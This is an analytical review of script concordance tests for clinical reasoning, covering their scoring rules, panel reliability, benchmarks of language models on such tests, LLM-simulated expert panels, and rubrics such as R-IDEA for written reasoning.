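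See, Tan and Lim (2014), in *The script concordance test for clinical reasoning*, examined how avoiding the extreme answers, −2 and +2, affects scores. Sixteen senior physicians set the key for two tests of lung and intensive-care medicine. On each test, avoiding extreme answers raised the scores of the ten lowest scorers by at least one standard deviation. The advantage disappeared in hypothetical versions of one test in which the panel's most common answer was extreme for half the questions.

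Wan, Tor and Hudson report on a medical school that adopted this balance in real examinations. In 2012, before the change, a final-year student could have passed with 51.3 by answering 0 to every question. On the eight papers from 2013 to 2016, the same strategy would have scored between 13.7 and 35, while the cohorts averaged 62 or more. Moving extreme answers one step towards 0 now lowered the average score of the weakest tenth of students on all eight papers, significantly on seven of them.

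This is good evidence that balancing is effective against the strategies that prompted it. But Custers predicts that students who notice that 0 is rarely the best answer will learn to avoid it. In the school's own figures, always answering −2 would have earned more than always answering 0 on most of the balanced papers. It would have scored between 30 and 47, which is still far below the cohorts' averages. An examiner should therefore calculate the score from repeating each of the five answers before using a paper.

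Balancing also changes what the test covers. A doctor seeing the man with the swollen leg must recognise that an old wrist fracture has no bearing on embolism, and questions with a modal answer of 0 test this skill. Lubarsky and colleagues acknowledge that limiting these questions gives up one of the format's distinctive features, and that every discarded question leaves some of the planned content untested. Filling half the test with questions that have extreme modal answers probably also gives too much weight to decisive findings, when the test is supposed to be about uncertainty.

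### Full marks for opposite answers

The scoring formula has a flaw that remains whatever the mix of modal answers on the test. Suppose ten experts judge whether a finding makes embolism more likely, and five answer −1 (less likely) while five answer +1 (more likely). Both answers are modal, so each earns the full point (5/5), even though they contradict each other. A candidate who answers 0, halfway between them, gets nothing.

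Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a finding makes a disease more or less likely, but for the same patient and the same background information, the finding cannot do both. Crediting both answers is easier to justify when the question is about a test or treatment, because doctors may weigh risks and benefits differently.

The usual reply is that well-run tests leave such questions out. Wan, Tor and Hudson's school drops or changes 20% to 30% of its questions because of how the panel's answers are spread. *Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT)* likewise excluded from its neurology and emergency medicine test every question whose panel answers did not cluster around the most common one. This prevents the contradiction, but only by discarding the strongest disagreements.

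Other scoring rules treat disagreement differently. In *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016) compared five of them, using 56 medical students' answers to questions about acute abdominal pain and a key set by sixteen surgeons. The table applies each rule to the earlier swollen-leg example, in which one expert chooses 0, two choose +1 and seven choose +2. It also gives the alpha that Goos and colleagues found in their data.

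| Rule | Credit for 0 | Credit for +1 | Credit for +2 | Alpha in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate: the standard formula | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Distance from the mode: 1 − distance/4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Distance from the panel's mean: 1 − distance/4 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Average of aggregate and distance from the mode | 0.32 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Single best answer: the mode or nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |

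Goos and colleagues judge the distance rules moderately better on statistical grounds, but think the aggregate rules may suit the test's content better. With 56 students, the differences in alpha between the first four rules are too small to show which type is better. A higher alpha also isn't always an improvement, because a candidate's habit of avoiding extreme answers affects many questions and can make scores look more consistent.

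The distance rules also produce odd results. When the panel divides evenly between −1 and +1, its mean is 0, so scoring by distance from the mean gives full marks to an answer that no expert chose. Scoring by distance from the mode gives at least half a point for 0 on every question, because 0 is never more than two steps away. With the radiation oncology test's modal answers, always answering 0 would earn a raw score of 77. This rule would also raise honest candidates' scores, so any advantage from always answering 0 would need checking.

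A three-point scale of "less likely", "no change" and "more likely" avoids some of these difficulties. According to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of examinations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage recommend a three-point scale because experts can misunderstand the five-point one. For the swollen leg, nine of the ten experts would choose "more likely", and a candidate would no longer lose 0.71 of a point for choosing +1 instead of +2. Bland and colleagues found that three options with a single best answer gave results similar to the standard formula on a five-point scale, and that scores rose with experience to a similar degree.

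Lubarsky and colleagues prefer to keep the five-point scale because random answers score lower on it. On their exams, random answers averaged between 43.7 and 53.8 on a three-point scale and between 35.8 and 42.6 on the five-point scale. But they compared the three-point guesses with real candidates' five-point scores. Real candidates would also score higher on a three-point scale, so the comparison overstates how well guessing would do relative to them.

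They also scored the three-point guesses with partial credit. If only the best of three answers earns a mark, always choosing "no change" would score no more than about 24% to 29% on these exams, the share of questions with a modal answer of 0. Examiners would still have to balance the direction of the findings. About two-thirds of the surgery questions had a negative modal answer, so always choosing "less likely" would get most of the surgery questions right.

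### How stable the experts' answers are

All these rules rely on the panel, and Cronbach's alpha is calculated with the panel's key held fixed. It can't show whether test-takers would get the same marks from another panel, or from the same panel a few months later. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage found that reliability studies had generally ignored both sources of error.

Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019), in *Experts’ responses in script concordance tests*, measured some of this error directly. Ten Argentine gastroenterologists who had served on an SCT panel answered 15 of its cases again nine months later, giving 150 pairs of answers. Agreement between the first and second answers was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.33. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two answers are close, so shifts between neighbouring answers do not fully explain the low figure. The experts still said they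 were confident in their answers.

The researchers then asked the experts about their reasoning:

- In 30 of the 150 instances (20%), the expert would not ordinarily have considered the proposed action at all.
- In 54 (36%), the expert would have collected more information first.
- In 30 (20%), the expert switched to a different answer after seeing the other experts' reasons.

Small changes of this kind can change a candidate's mark considerably. If two of the seven experts who chose +2 for the swollen leg switched to +1, the panel would have five votes for +2 and four for +1. The credit for +1 would rise from 0.29 to 0.80, even though eight of the ten experts kept their answers.

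Experts could also agree on the scale while disagreeing about the patient. The researchers found 133 instances in which a group of experts agreed on how a new finding changed the case for an action. In 118 of them, members of the group had disagreed about the action before they saw the finding. Similarly, two doctors might both answer that the swollen leg makes a scan "more appropriate" when one had already decided to order it and the other still would not. The experts also considered what their own hospitals could offer, which the cases did not specify.

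In a commentary published with the study, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019) accepted that these findings threaten the reliability of scores and cast doubt on the content of some questions (reprinted in Wan's thesis, *Exploring the Validity of Script Concordance Testing to Assess the Clinical Reasoning*, 2020). Their main reservation was that Lineberry and colleagues had adapted the cases from real histories and kept much of the detail, while guides to the SCT recommend brief, poorly defined cases. This may limit how far the results apply to ordinary tests. But shorter cases would leave experts to assume more, which could make their answers less stable.

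A larger panel would reduce the effect of random changes of mind, but it would not help when most members would have asked for an electrocardiogram before answering.

### Checking the experts before marking the candidates

Examiners can also check the key for faulty answers. In *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration*, Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne (2026) asked 16 experienced physiotherapists to answer 21 vignettes and briefly justify each answer. The researchers then compared two ways of finding problems among the 336 answers.

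One way to check the experts' answers was to read their written justifications. In 37 cases (11%), the justification did not clearly support the number the expert had chosen. The evidence of a mismatch was strong in six cases, moderate in 11 and weak in 20, where the justification was too incomplete to be sure. The other way was to use a Rasch model, which estimates how likely each expert is to choose each answer, given the expert's general level, the difficulty of the question and the area of care. The model flagged 11 answers as unexpected. Only three of these were among the 37 cases, and none of the three had strong evidence of a mismatch.

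The researchers tried seven ways of removing suspect answers and compared the results with the original key. One used the model alone, three used the justifications alone, and three used both.

| Method | Answers removed | Separation between experts (ideally 0) | Experts who closely fit the model's expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0 | 0.44 | 8 of 16 |
| Model alone | 11 | 0.99 | 12 of 16 |
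| Justifications alone | 11 to 37 | 0.42 to 0.71 | 9 or 10 of 16 |
| Both | 3 to 15 | 0.59 to 0.67 | 11 to 14 of 16 |

No method made the experts noticeably more alike, perhaps because strict recruitment had already produced a uniform panel. Perdrix and colleagues recommend combining the two checks, mainly because each found problems that the other missed. The model flagged one expert with four unexpected answers. This expert's reasons had seemed to match the chosen numbers, but two researchers independently checked them against physiotherapy theory and practice and judged the answers wrong.

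That episode undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Perdrix and colleagues write that the model would have wrongly excluded eight answers whose justifications were consistent. Four of those eight appear to be the answers they later rejected as clinically wrong. A justification can match the chosen number and still be mistaken, like the only-cause rationale, which supports a false certainty.

The improvement in fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers removed answers partly for fitting the model badly and then measured fit on what remained. They had no students' scores, so it is still unknown whether a calibrated key would rank students better. The clearest result is that about one expert answer in ten did not clearly follow from the expert's own stated reason, and statistical screening missed nearly all of these.

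### Popular answers and missing rivals

Custers objects to using popularity as a standard at all, so even a perfectly stable scoring key would not satisfy him. He agrees with the test's designers that clinical reasoning should be defensible and need not match one correct answer. But he regards scoring by the panel's most common answer as a milder version of the fallacy that a belief is true because most people hold it. An answer's popularity does not show whether it is well argued. The panel never has to give its arguments, so candidates who lose marks cannot find out why.

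Custers also objects on ethical grounds. Examiners may see 0.29 as partial credit for choosing +1, but a candidate whose career depends on the exam may see it as a penalty for agreeing with two qualified experts. If those experts were wrong, their answer should earn nothing, and if they were right, taking away 0.71 is hard to justify. Defenders can reply that the more popular expert answer is more likely to be right. That may be true on average, but it doesn't show that an answer with seven votes is three and a half times as good as one with two.

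Another objection is that an SCT question names one diagnosis and asks how a finding changes its likelihood, while the standard instructions tell candidates to ignore other diagnoses. But when diagnoses compete, evidence for one is evidence against the rest, because their probabilities have to add up to 1. Psychologists call the failure to consider how a finding affects the alternatives pseudodiagnosticity, and Custers thinks the SCT encourages it.

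The man with the swollen leg shows the difference. Suppose that before the doctor sees the leg, the probabilities are 15% for embolism, 25% for a heart attack and 60% for everything else, and that only one of these is the cause. A swollen leg is four times as common with embolism as with the other causes, so the relative weights become 60, 25 and 60. The probability of a heart attack falls to 25/145, or about 17%, so a candidate who remembers embolism would answer −1. One who considers the heart attack alone would answer 0, because a heart attack neither causes nor prevents a swollen leg.

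van den Broek, van Asperen and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of two different instructional formats on scores and reliability*, tested whether such instructions matter. They gave 59 final-year medical students the same 100 questions on a three-point scale. About half received the standard instruction to ignore other diagnoses, and the rest were told to take them into account. One example described a crying toddler with suspected constipation who keeps tugging at his ear. Under the standard instruction, the tugging has no influence on constipation. Under the other, it suggests an ear infection and so makes constipation less likely.

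| | Ignore other diagnoses | Consider other diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| "No influence" as a share of answers | 40.2% | 23.3% |
| Mean score | 82.9 | 81.5 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The instruction clearly changed how students answered, but not their average score. The similar averages do not show that the instruction is harmless, because each group was scored against its own key, from nine general practitioners who had followed the same instruction as the students in that group. "No influence" could earn full marks in one group and "less likely" in the other.

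Students and several experts said that ignoring other diagnoses felt unnatural, but scores were much less reliable when students were allowed to consider them. The students may have had different rival diagnoses in mind, which nobody recorded. The small panels and easy questions probably lowered reliability under both instructions. Making the task more like real practice does not necessarily make the scores more consistent.

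### Uses that remain

The case for the SCT is strongest in teaching, where a misleading score does little harm and discussion can correct it. Custers would allow only this use, and suggests a classroom contest to find the student who thinks most like an experienced doctor. Lineberry and colleagues also think SCT-like questions could help guide learning. Students should see the experts' reasons as well as the distribution of their answers, since the gastroenterologists changed their own answers in a fifth of instances after reading their colleagues' reasons.

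The test can also help evaluate a course if the researchers describe the result accurately. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which reports on training for several health professions, used a scoring key from 13 geriatricians and states that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard.

High-stakes use is harder to defend. Custers rejects it, and Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reject the standard formula, while Wan, Tor and Hudson's school uses the test in examinations that count. An examiner who follows the school should at least meet these conditions:

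- At least 15 experts set the key, and some of them answer again later to show how stable it is.
- Each expert writes a reason, and someone checks both that it supports the answer and that it is medically sound.
- No question gives substantial credit to answers in opposite directions.
- Repeating any one answer, or avoiding the extremes, does not help a candidate to pass.
- The panel and the candidates receive the same instruction about rival diagnoses.

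Most of the questions that pass these checks will have one clearly favoured answer. For those, a format with three options and a single best answer would be simpler to explain to candidates, and the results from Bland and colleagues suggest it would work almost as well. Questions on which good doctors remain divided are better suited to a format where candidates give their reasons and a marker judges them.

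## Script concordance tests taken by language models

A language model can take an unmodified script concordance test (SCT), because each answer is one of five numbers and a panel has already set the key. The main study of this kind is *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 by Liam McCoy of the University of Alberta and colleagues. The models scored lower than they usually do on multiple-choice exams, and they chose the ends of the scale too often. Those extreme answers may have contributed to the low scores, because the standard scoring formula gives an exaggerated answer little credit even when its direction is right.

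### 750 questions and ten models

McCoy and colleagues collected 750 questions from ten datasets, covering several countries and specialties. According to their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), nine of the ten had never been released, so their answers are less likely to have been in the models' training data. Expert panels supplied the answer keys. The preprint compares the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training), spread over the ten datasets.

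The preprint covered four models, and the journal version covered ten. The table gives the journal's figures where PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, reports them. The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro come from the preprint. A reasoning model is trained to write a long reasoning trace before it answers.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Score |
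|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | No | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | No | 58.8% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | No | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | Yes | 52.1% |

Each score has a margin of 1.2 to 1.4 points. PcMED Project labels these margins standard deviations, but they are about the size of the expected standard error for an average over 750 questions. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little. The preprint reports 63.6% for GPT-4o and 58.5% for o1-preview, nearly the same as the journal's figures.

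The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. As with human candidates, o3's score of 67.8 does not mean that 32% of its answers were wrong. Expert panels have typically averaged in the high 70s or the 80s on their own tests, so o3 was perhaps 10 to 15 points below an expert. On the three human exams that Lubarsky and colleagues checked, answering 0 to every question would have earned about 52. If the keys in this benchmark distribute credit similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, at the bottom of the table, scored no better than a candidate who ignored the findings.

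All these models are now old. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on the same 750 questions as one of 30 medical benchmarks. They plot the SCT scores in a heatmap but discuss only the combined rankings, and they do not compare the models with doctors. It is therefore still unclear whether newer models have caught up with attending physicians on these questions.

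### Bad reasoning or a habit of exaggeration

The models chose the ends of the scale, −2 and +2, disproportionately often and 0 too rarely. McCoy and colleagues describe this as overconfidence and interpret it as a failure to recognise when new information should change nothing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training models to reason step by step may lead them to commit too early.

Part of the shortfall may also come from how the models use the rating scale rather than how they weigh the evidence, though this is an inference and not a finding of the study. Human candidates can gain marks on many SCTs by avoiding the ends of the scale, so a model that favors the ends would lose marks.

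The radiation oncology exam from Quebec shows how large the loss could be. Its modal answer was −2, 0 or +2 for 40% of questions and −1 or +1 for the other 60%. Assume again that an answer next to the modal one earns 0.4. Imagine a test-taker who always knows whether a finding raises the likelihood, lowers it or leaves it alone, but who answers −2 or +2 whenever the finding matters:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.64

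A second hypothetical test-taker gives the modal answer to 64% of the questions and gets the direction backwards on the rest. A reversed answer is at least two steps from the modal one and earns nothing here, so this test-taker also scores 0.64. GPT-4o's 63.9% could in principle come from either kind of test-taker. The first would be a fairly good adviser who expresses judgments coarsely, while the second would mislead a doctor about a third of the time.

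Rescoring the answers on a three-point scale would distinguish the test-taker who exaggerates from the one who reverses directions. The researchers would merge −2 with −1 and +1 with +2 for both models and people, since both can lose marks at the ends of the scale, then give a mark only for the panel's most common answer. The first test-taker's score would rise to 100%, while the second's would stay at 64%. If the gap between the models and the attending physicians shrank, the reduction would be due to differences in strength, and the remaining gap to differences in direction or relevance.

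Merging the scale to three points would not remove the errors models make by underusing 0. A model that counts an old wrist fracture as evidence for embolism would still be wrong. Researchers should therefore report results separately for questions where the panel's most common answer is 0.

Strength also matters in practice, because a doctor who reads that embolism is "much more likely" may stop looking for a heart attack. To score strength without relying on the labels, researchers could ask for a probability before and after each finding. If a model and a doctor both move from 15% to 41%, they have judged the leg finding the same way, even if the model calls the change +2 and the doctor calls it +1.

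### The same model on MedQA and on script concordance

One experiment bears on this question, although it did not include the rescoring. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered licensing-exam questions from MedQA and public questions from the SCT benchmark, either normally or with a prompt telling it to apply clinical reasoning strategies step by step first.

| Prompt | MedQA | SCT questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 77.7% |
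| Step by step | 93.0% | 74.7% |

The drop in the SCT score was not statistically significant. Both SCT scores are well above the one McCoy and colleagues report for o3, a stronger model. This suggests that the questions were selected or scored differently, so only the comparison within the experiment is informative.

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 overestimate the effect of new information and choose extreme ratings more often. Sampling several answers to each question and taking the most common one improved the step-by-step score on MedQA but made no meaningful difference on the SCT. Because this kind of voting cancels out random errors, the model's SCT errors were probably mostly consistent. Consistent exaggeration could explain them, but so could a consistent misunderstanding of the medicine.

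The model's confidence also matched its accuracy less well on the SCT than on MedQA, and was less useful for separating good answers from bad ones. Step-by-step prompting improved both measures on both tests even though it made the model's ratings more extreme, which makes it hard to call the model simply overconfident. When the researchers examined GPT-4.1's written explanations, they found that it could choose reasoning strategies that suited the situation and showed some awareness of its own reasoning. This is consistent with the model losing some marks when it turns a reasonable judgement into a number, but does not prove it.

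It is also not settled that reasoning training lowers SCT scores. The best model in McCoy and colleagues' study, o3, is a reasoning model. Warner and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and found that more effort improved results on nearly every dataset, and the SCT is not one of the two exceptions they name.

### Real emergency patients and competing diagnoses

In an ordinary SCT question, candidates consider one hypothesis and must treat each finding separately. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025; current version 2026) changed both rules. This benchmark uses 25,174 anonymised notes on 3,437 patients who visited the emergency department of a large academic hospital. For the SCT part, emergency physicians wrote 194 cases from these notes, each with three to five possible diagnoses. In other parts, models judge urgency, name the final diagnosis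 and decide whether to admit the patient.

The evidence arrives in stages, such as an examination finding, then a blood test, then a scan. At each stage the model rates how the new evidence changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 to +2, and ranks the competing diagnoses. For the man with the swollen leg, it would rate how the swelling changes the likelihood of embolism and decide whether embolism now ranks above a heart attack. The ranking answers the objection that the SCT trains people to ignore rival diagnoses.

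Two emergency physicians scored the 787 items independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Mehandru and colleagues then measured how well each model agreed with the resulting consensus, using weighted kappa in place of the SCT's aggregate credit:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The disagreement for each answer is its distance from the consensus divided by four. If the consensus on the swollen leg is +2, the disagreement is 0.25 for an answer of +1, 0.5 for 0 and 1 for −2. The expected disagreement is the average the model would get by assigning the same mix of answers to the items at random. If the observed average were 0.12 and the expected average 0.36, kappa would be 1 − 0.12/0.36, or 0.67.

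Weighted kappa corrects a serious fault of aggregate scoring, because a model that always answered 0 would do only as well as chance predicts and get a kappa of 0. However, it still penalises a model that judges every direction correctly but exaggerates every change, so it does not separate response style from reasoning either.

Eight models took the test, and their kappas ranged from 0.538 to 0.691. The table shows six of them, with and without a physician's written rationale for the current stage.

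| Model | Kappa alone | Kappa with rationale | Correct final diagnosis alone | Correct final diagnosis with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.809 | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.795 | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.796 | 70.1% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.771 | 63.4% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.756 | 64.2% | 78.9% |
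| Phi-4 | 0.538 | 0.719 | 49.5% | 70.6% |

Extended reasoning did not help. GPT-5.2 Thinking did not differ significantly from GPT-5.2 in its updates or its rankings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses significantly worse when it reasoned at length. The researchers did not vary how long the models could reason, so longer reasoning might have changed the result.

The two physicians gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. Comparing that figure with the models' kappas can't show whether the models agree with doctors better than doctors agree with each other, because exact agreement gives no credit for near misses and makes no allowance for chance. The final rankings of the diagnoses allow a fairer comparison, because the paper reports the same rank correlation statistic for both. The physicians' rankings correlated at 0.766 with each other. Without help, the models' rankings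 correlated with the consensus at between 0.443 and 0.634.

Mehandru and colleagues also report that accuracy fell as evidence accumulated, probably because early mistakes carried over into later rankings. But in their results, seven of the eight models reached the right final diagnosis more often after working through the stages than when they received all the evidence at once, which makes it less clear that working in stages caused the decline.

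The counts of non-zero answers are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to avoid 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking gave 737 non-zero answers, GPT-5.2 Thinking 323 and DeepSeek R1 374. If these counts cover all 787 items, six of the eight models answered 0 on 45% to 60% of them. DeepSeek R1 was also in McCoy and colleagues' study, where the models as a group used 0 too little. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a tendency that changes this much with the format is a poor basis for general claims about how models reason.

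### What the physicians' rationales added

The rationales explained why the evidence should or should not change the ranking, without adding new clinical facts. Every model improved when it received them. Mehandru and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may have lacked a way to structure and update their beliefs more than they lacked medical knowledge.

They also caution that a rationale may help by pointing to the finding or diagnosis that matters. Some rationales went further and stated a conclusion outright. In one of the paper's examples, the physician explains that embolism is not typically linked with abdominal tenderness and concludes that it is the least likely diagnosis. A model that copies that conclusion into its ranking will score better even though its reasoning has not improved.

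The pattern of gains fits this worry. Adding the rationales from all earlier stages further improved every model's rankings but slightly lowered every model's kappa for the individual updates. The earlier rationales contain judgements about which diagnosis is ahead, which help with a ranking but give little information about how much the latest blood test should change a diagnosis's likelihood. One useful control would give the model only the name of the relevant finding, and another would give the physician's reason without its conclusion. If the name alone helped as much as the full rationale, the benefit would have come from directing the model's attention to the finding.

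### One key from two doctors

The original SCT gives partial credit for minority answers because its designers expect competent doctors to differ. ER-Reason's adjudication removes that feature. Suppose one physician scores the swollen leg +1, another scores it +2, and a third resolves the disagreement by choosing +2. The answer key then contains only +2, so a model that agrees with the first physician is counted as making a small error.

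Two qualified physicians gave exactly the same score on 52.6% of the 787 items. On the other 373 or so, at least one of them disagreed with the final key, because two different scores can't both match it. Some of those disagreements will have been mistakes that adjudication rightly corrected, but the key doesn't show which.

Mehandru and colleagues used three physicians because the work requires specialists and takes a lot of their time. A panel of 15 would have needed almost 12,000 ratings for the items alone. Scoring each model against both original annotators as well as the consensus would improve the evaluation with less effort. If a model's errors fell mostly on items where the two annotators had disagreed, its kappa would understate how defensible its answers were.

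### Panels made of language models

Expert panels are expensive, so using language models in their place is attractive. Hudon, Phan and colleagues tried this in cardiology and lung medicine in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* (2025). Charlin, who helped invent the SCT, was one of the researchers. ChatGPT-4o wrote 32 questions, and 25 second-year medical students in Montreal answered them. The scoring key came from six simulated experts: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot, each with and without the students' lecture notes and clinical guidelines in its prompt.

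Answers from the models with course material had an average correlation of 0.64 with the students' answers, compared with 0.41 for the models without it. Students also chose explanations from the models with course material as the most helpful far more often. Hudon and colleagues conclude that models prepared this way can reliably simulate expert clinical reasoning.

The study cannot support that conclusion, because no human experts answered the questions. It shows that models given the lecture notes answered somewhat like students who had taken the course. If the expert panel on a normal SCT answered like students, that would be a reason to replace it, so agreement with second-year students is little evidence of expertise.

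The students' lowest average score, 0.15 out of 1, was on a question about how a normal oxygen level affects the hypothesis of pneumonia severe enough to need hospital admission. Either most of the students misread this reassuring finding or the simulated panel did. The test lacked a check by a few lung specialists, who could have determined which explanation was right.

The scoring also has problems. Many students received 0.75 for an answer, which the standard formula can't produce with six panellists because it would take four votes for one answer and three for another. The credits seem to follow a rule based on distance from the modal answer, which gives more credit for near misses. The reported averages for the 32 questions add up to 24.4, but the paper gives the average total as 22.8. It also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76, while the reported spreads imply about 0.65.

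The six-member panel was less varied than its size suggests, because it contained three products, each used twice, and Copilot relied on OpenAI's models. Disagreements on a human panel are informative because its members trained in different places and saw different patients. Two copies of ChatGPT-4o differ only in their prompts and in the randomness of their answers. The copies without course material often defaulted to "no influence", so part of the variation in the key may have come from the prompt rather than from real clinical uncertainty.

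Unanimous answers can also be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each MedQA question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59% of the test), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

When Wang and colleagues showed the model evidence against its unanimous answers, it changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but it still kept most of the wrong ones. Eight samples from one small model are more likely to share a mistake than answers from six different large models, so these rates don't apply directly to a simulated panel. Shared mistakes are still a risk there, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The researchers could count the errors only because MedQA has an answer key.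 An SCT's key comes from the panel's own answers, so a mistake shared by every simulated expert would be scored as correct, and examiners would probably keep the question because the panel agreed so well.

Researchers could test a simulated panel by giving it questions that a human panel has already answered. They would need to compare the full spread of votes, since a simulated panel that matches the most common answer may still give the wrong credit for less common answers. McCoy and colleagues' benchmark provides a partial check. GPT-4o, the model behind one of the simulated experts in Montreal, scored 64% against real panels, below senior residents and attending physicians. Course notes might raise that score, but Hudon and colleagues did not test this against human experts.

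## Rating written clinical reasoning with a general rubric

The methods so far mark reasoning against material specific to each case, whether a reference text, a list of key points or a panel's answers. A general rubric instead describes qualities that a good account of any patient should have, such as a clear summary, a ranked list of possible diagnoses and reasons for the ranking. Many different lines of reasoning can therefore earn full marks. For example, one doctor might rank embolism first because of the swollen leg, while another ranks a heart attack first and explains why.

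Medical educators use general rubrics to mark the notes trainees write when admitting a patient to hospital. Researchers have used the best-known one, R-IDEA, to compare language models with doctors, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored almost perfectly on it. But a rater can award all ten R-IDEA points without checking whether the reasoning is correct.

### IDEA and its revision

Elizabeth Baker and colleagues published the original tool, IDEA, in 2015 for medical students' admission notes. It has 15 items, and its name comes from four things a student should write after recording the history and examination:

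- Interpretive summary: the patient's problem in a sentence or two.
- Differential diagnosis: the possible diagnoses, with a commitment to the most likely one.
- Explanation: the reasons for choosing that diagnosis.
- Alternatives: the other diagnoses, with reasons for ranking them lower.

Raters mark each of the four on a three-point scale, but the tool does not describe what earns each mark. When 22 trained raters used it, their agreement was only fair to moderate.

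In *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, Schaye, Miller and colleagues kept the four parts and wrote a description for every mark. The resulting tool, R-IDEA, has a maximum of ten points. The summary is worth four because the developers regard summarizing a patient as a separate skill. The other three parts, which they consider closely related, are worth two points each.

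Two invented notes on the man with the swollen leg show how the points work. For this example, suppose that he also smokes. The "brief note" is sound but hurried:

> A 45-year-old man has had chest pain and breathlessness for five hours, and his right leg is swollen. I'm worried about a clot in the lungs because of the leg, but the cause could also be cardiac. The plan is an ECG now, then a CT.

The "full note" is well organised and dangerous:

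> A 45-year-old smoker has had acute chest pain and breathlessness for five hours, and one leg is swollen. The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, and a heart attack is less likely. It is embolism because only embolism causes chest pain and breathlessness together, and because his leg is swollen. It is not a heart attack because he is only 45 and the pain has lasted for hours. He needs a CT now and does not need an ECG.

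| Part | What earns points | Brief note | Full note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary (0–4) | One each for key risk factors, main complaint, time course, and medical terms such as "acute" or "unilateral" | 2 | 4 |
| Differential (0–2) | One if it is only implied, or names a category such as "cardiac"; two if it is explicit and ranked | 1 | 2 |
| Explanation (0–2) | One for one piece of patient data, two for two or more | 1 | 2 |
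| Alternatives (0–2) | The same, for at least one alternative | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 4 | 10 |

The full note gets a perfect score even though its main rule is false and both its reasons for dismissing a heart attack are bad. Smokers of 45 do have heart attacks, and the pain can last for hours. The decision to skip the electrocardiogram does not lower the score either, because R-IDEA does not cover the plan.

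The raters in Schaye and colleagues' study had only part of each patient's record, so they judged whether a note demonstrated reasoning but did not judge its accuracy. Schaye and colleagues expected that, in practice, a supervisor would assess both. A supervisor who knew this patient would immediately stop the plan in the full note, but someone who saw only the score would not know that anything was wrong.

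Other versions of IDEA score accuracy. Stritch School of Medicine adapted it into a nine-point form that requires accurately describing the key features of each diagnosis to earn the top mark for diagnostic reasoning. The full note would not qualify for that mark, but the rater would need enough medical knowledge to recognize this.

### Where the pass mark comes from

A score of six or more on R-IDEA counts as high-quality documentation. Schaye and colleagues set this pass mark with the Hofstee method, which combines expert judgment with actual scores. Four physicians each stated the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept. The researchers averaged the answers and drew a line on a graph from the lowest pass mark and highest failure rate to the highest pass mark and lowest failure rate. The final pass mark is where this line crosses the curve showing the actual failure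 rate at each possible pass mark.

Suppose the physicians would accept a pass mark from 5 to 7 and a failure rate from 30% to 60% (these limits are invented). The line then runs from 60% at a mark of 5 to 30% at a mark of 7, passing through 45% at 6. In the real sample, 47% of notes scored below 6, so the line and the results would cross very close to 6.

If the trainees had written better notes, the same limits would have produced a higher pass mark. "High quality" therefore partly means good compared with the trainees in the sample. They averaged 3.37 out of 4 for the summary but only 0.49 out of 2 for explaining alternatives. A note can reach six with a full summary, an unranked differential and one reason for the main diagnosis, without explaining why the alternatives are less likely.

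### A tool for spoken reasoning

The Assessment of Reasoning Tool (ART), published in 2018, is for teachers listening to a trainee present a patient. It covers five domains:

- collecting information with possible diagnoses in mind
- summing up the problem
- ranking the diagnoses, including any that a doctor must not miss
- choosing tests that are worth their cost and risk
- awareness of one's own thinking and its biases.

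The teacher rates the first four as minimal, partial or complete, rates the last on a two-point scale, and adds an overall rating. ART has no pass mark because it is meant to guide feedback, not replace formal examinations. Some of the ten teachers who tried it asked which level counted as competent.

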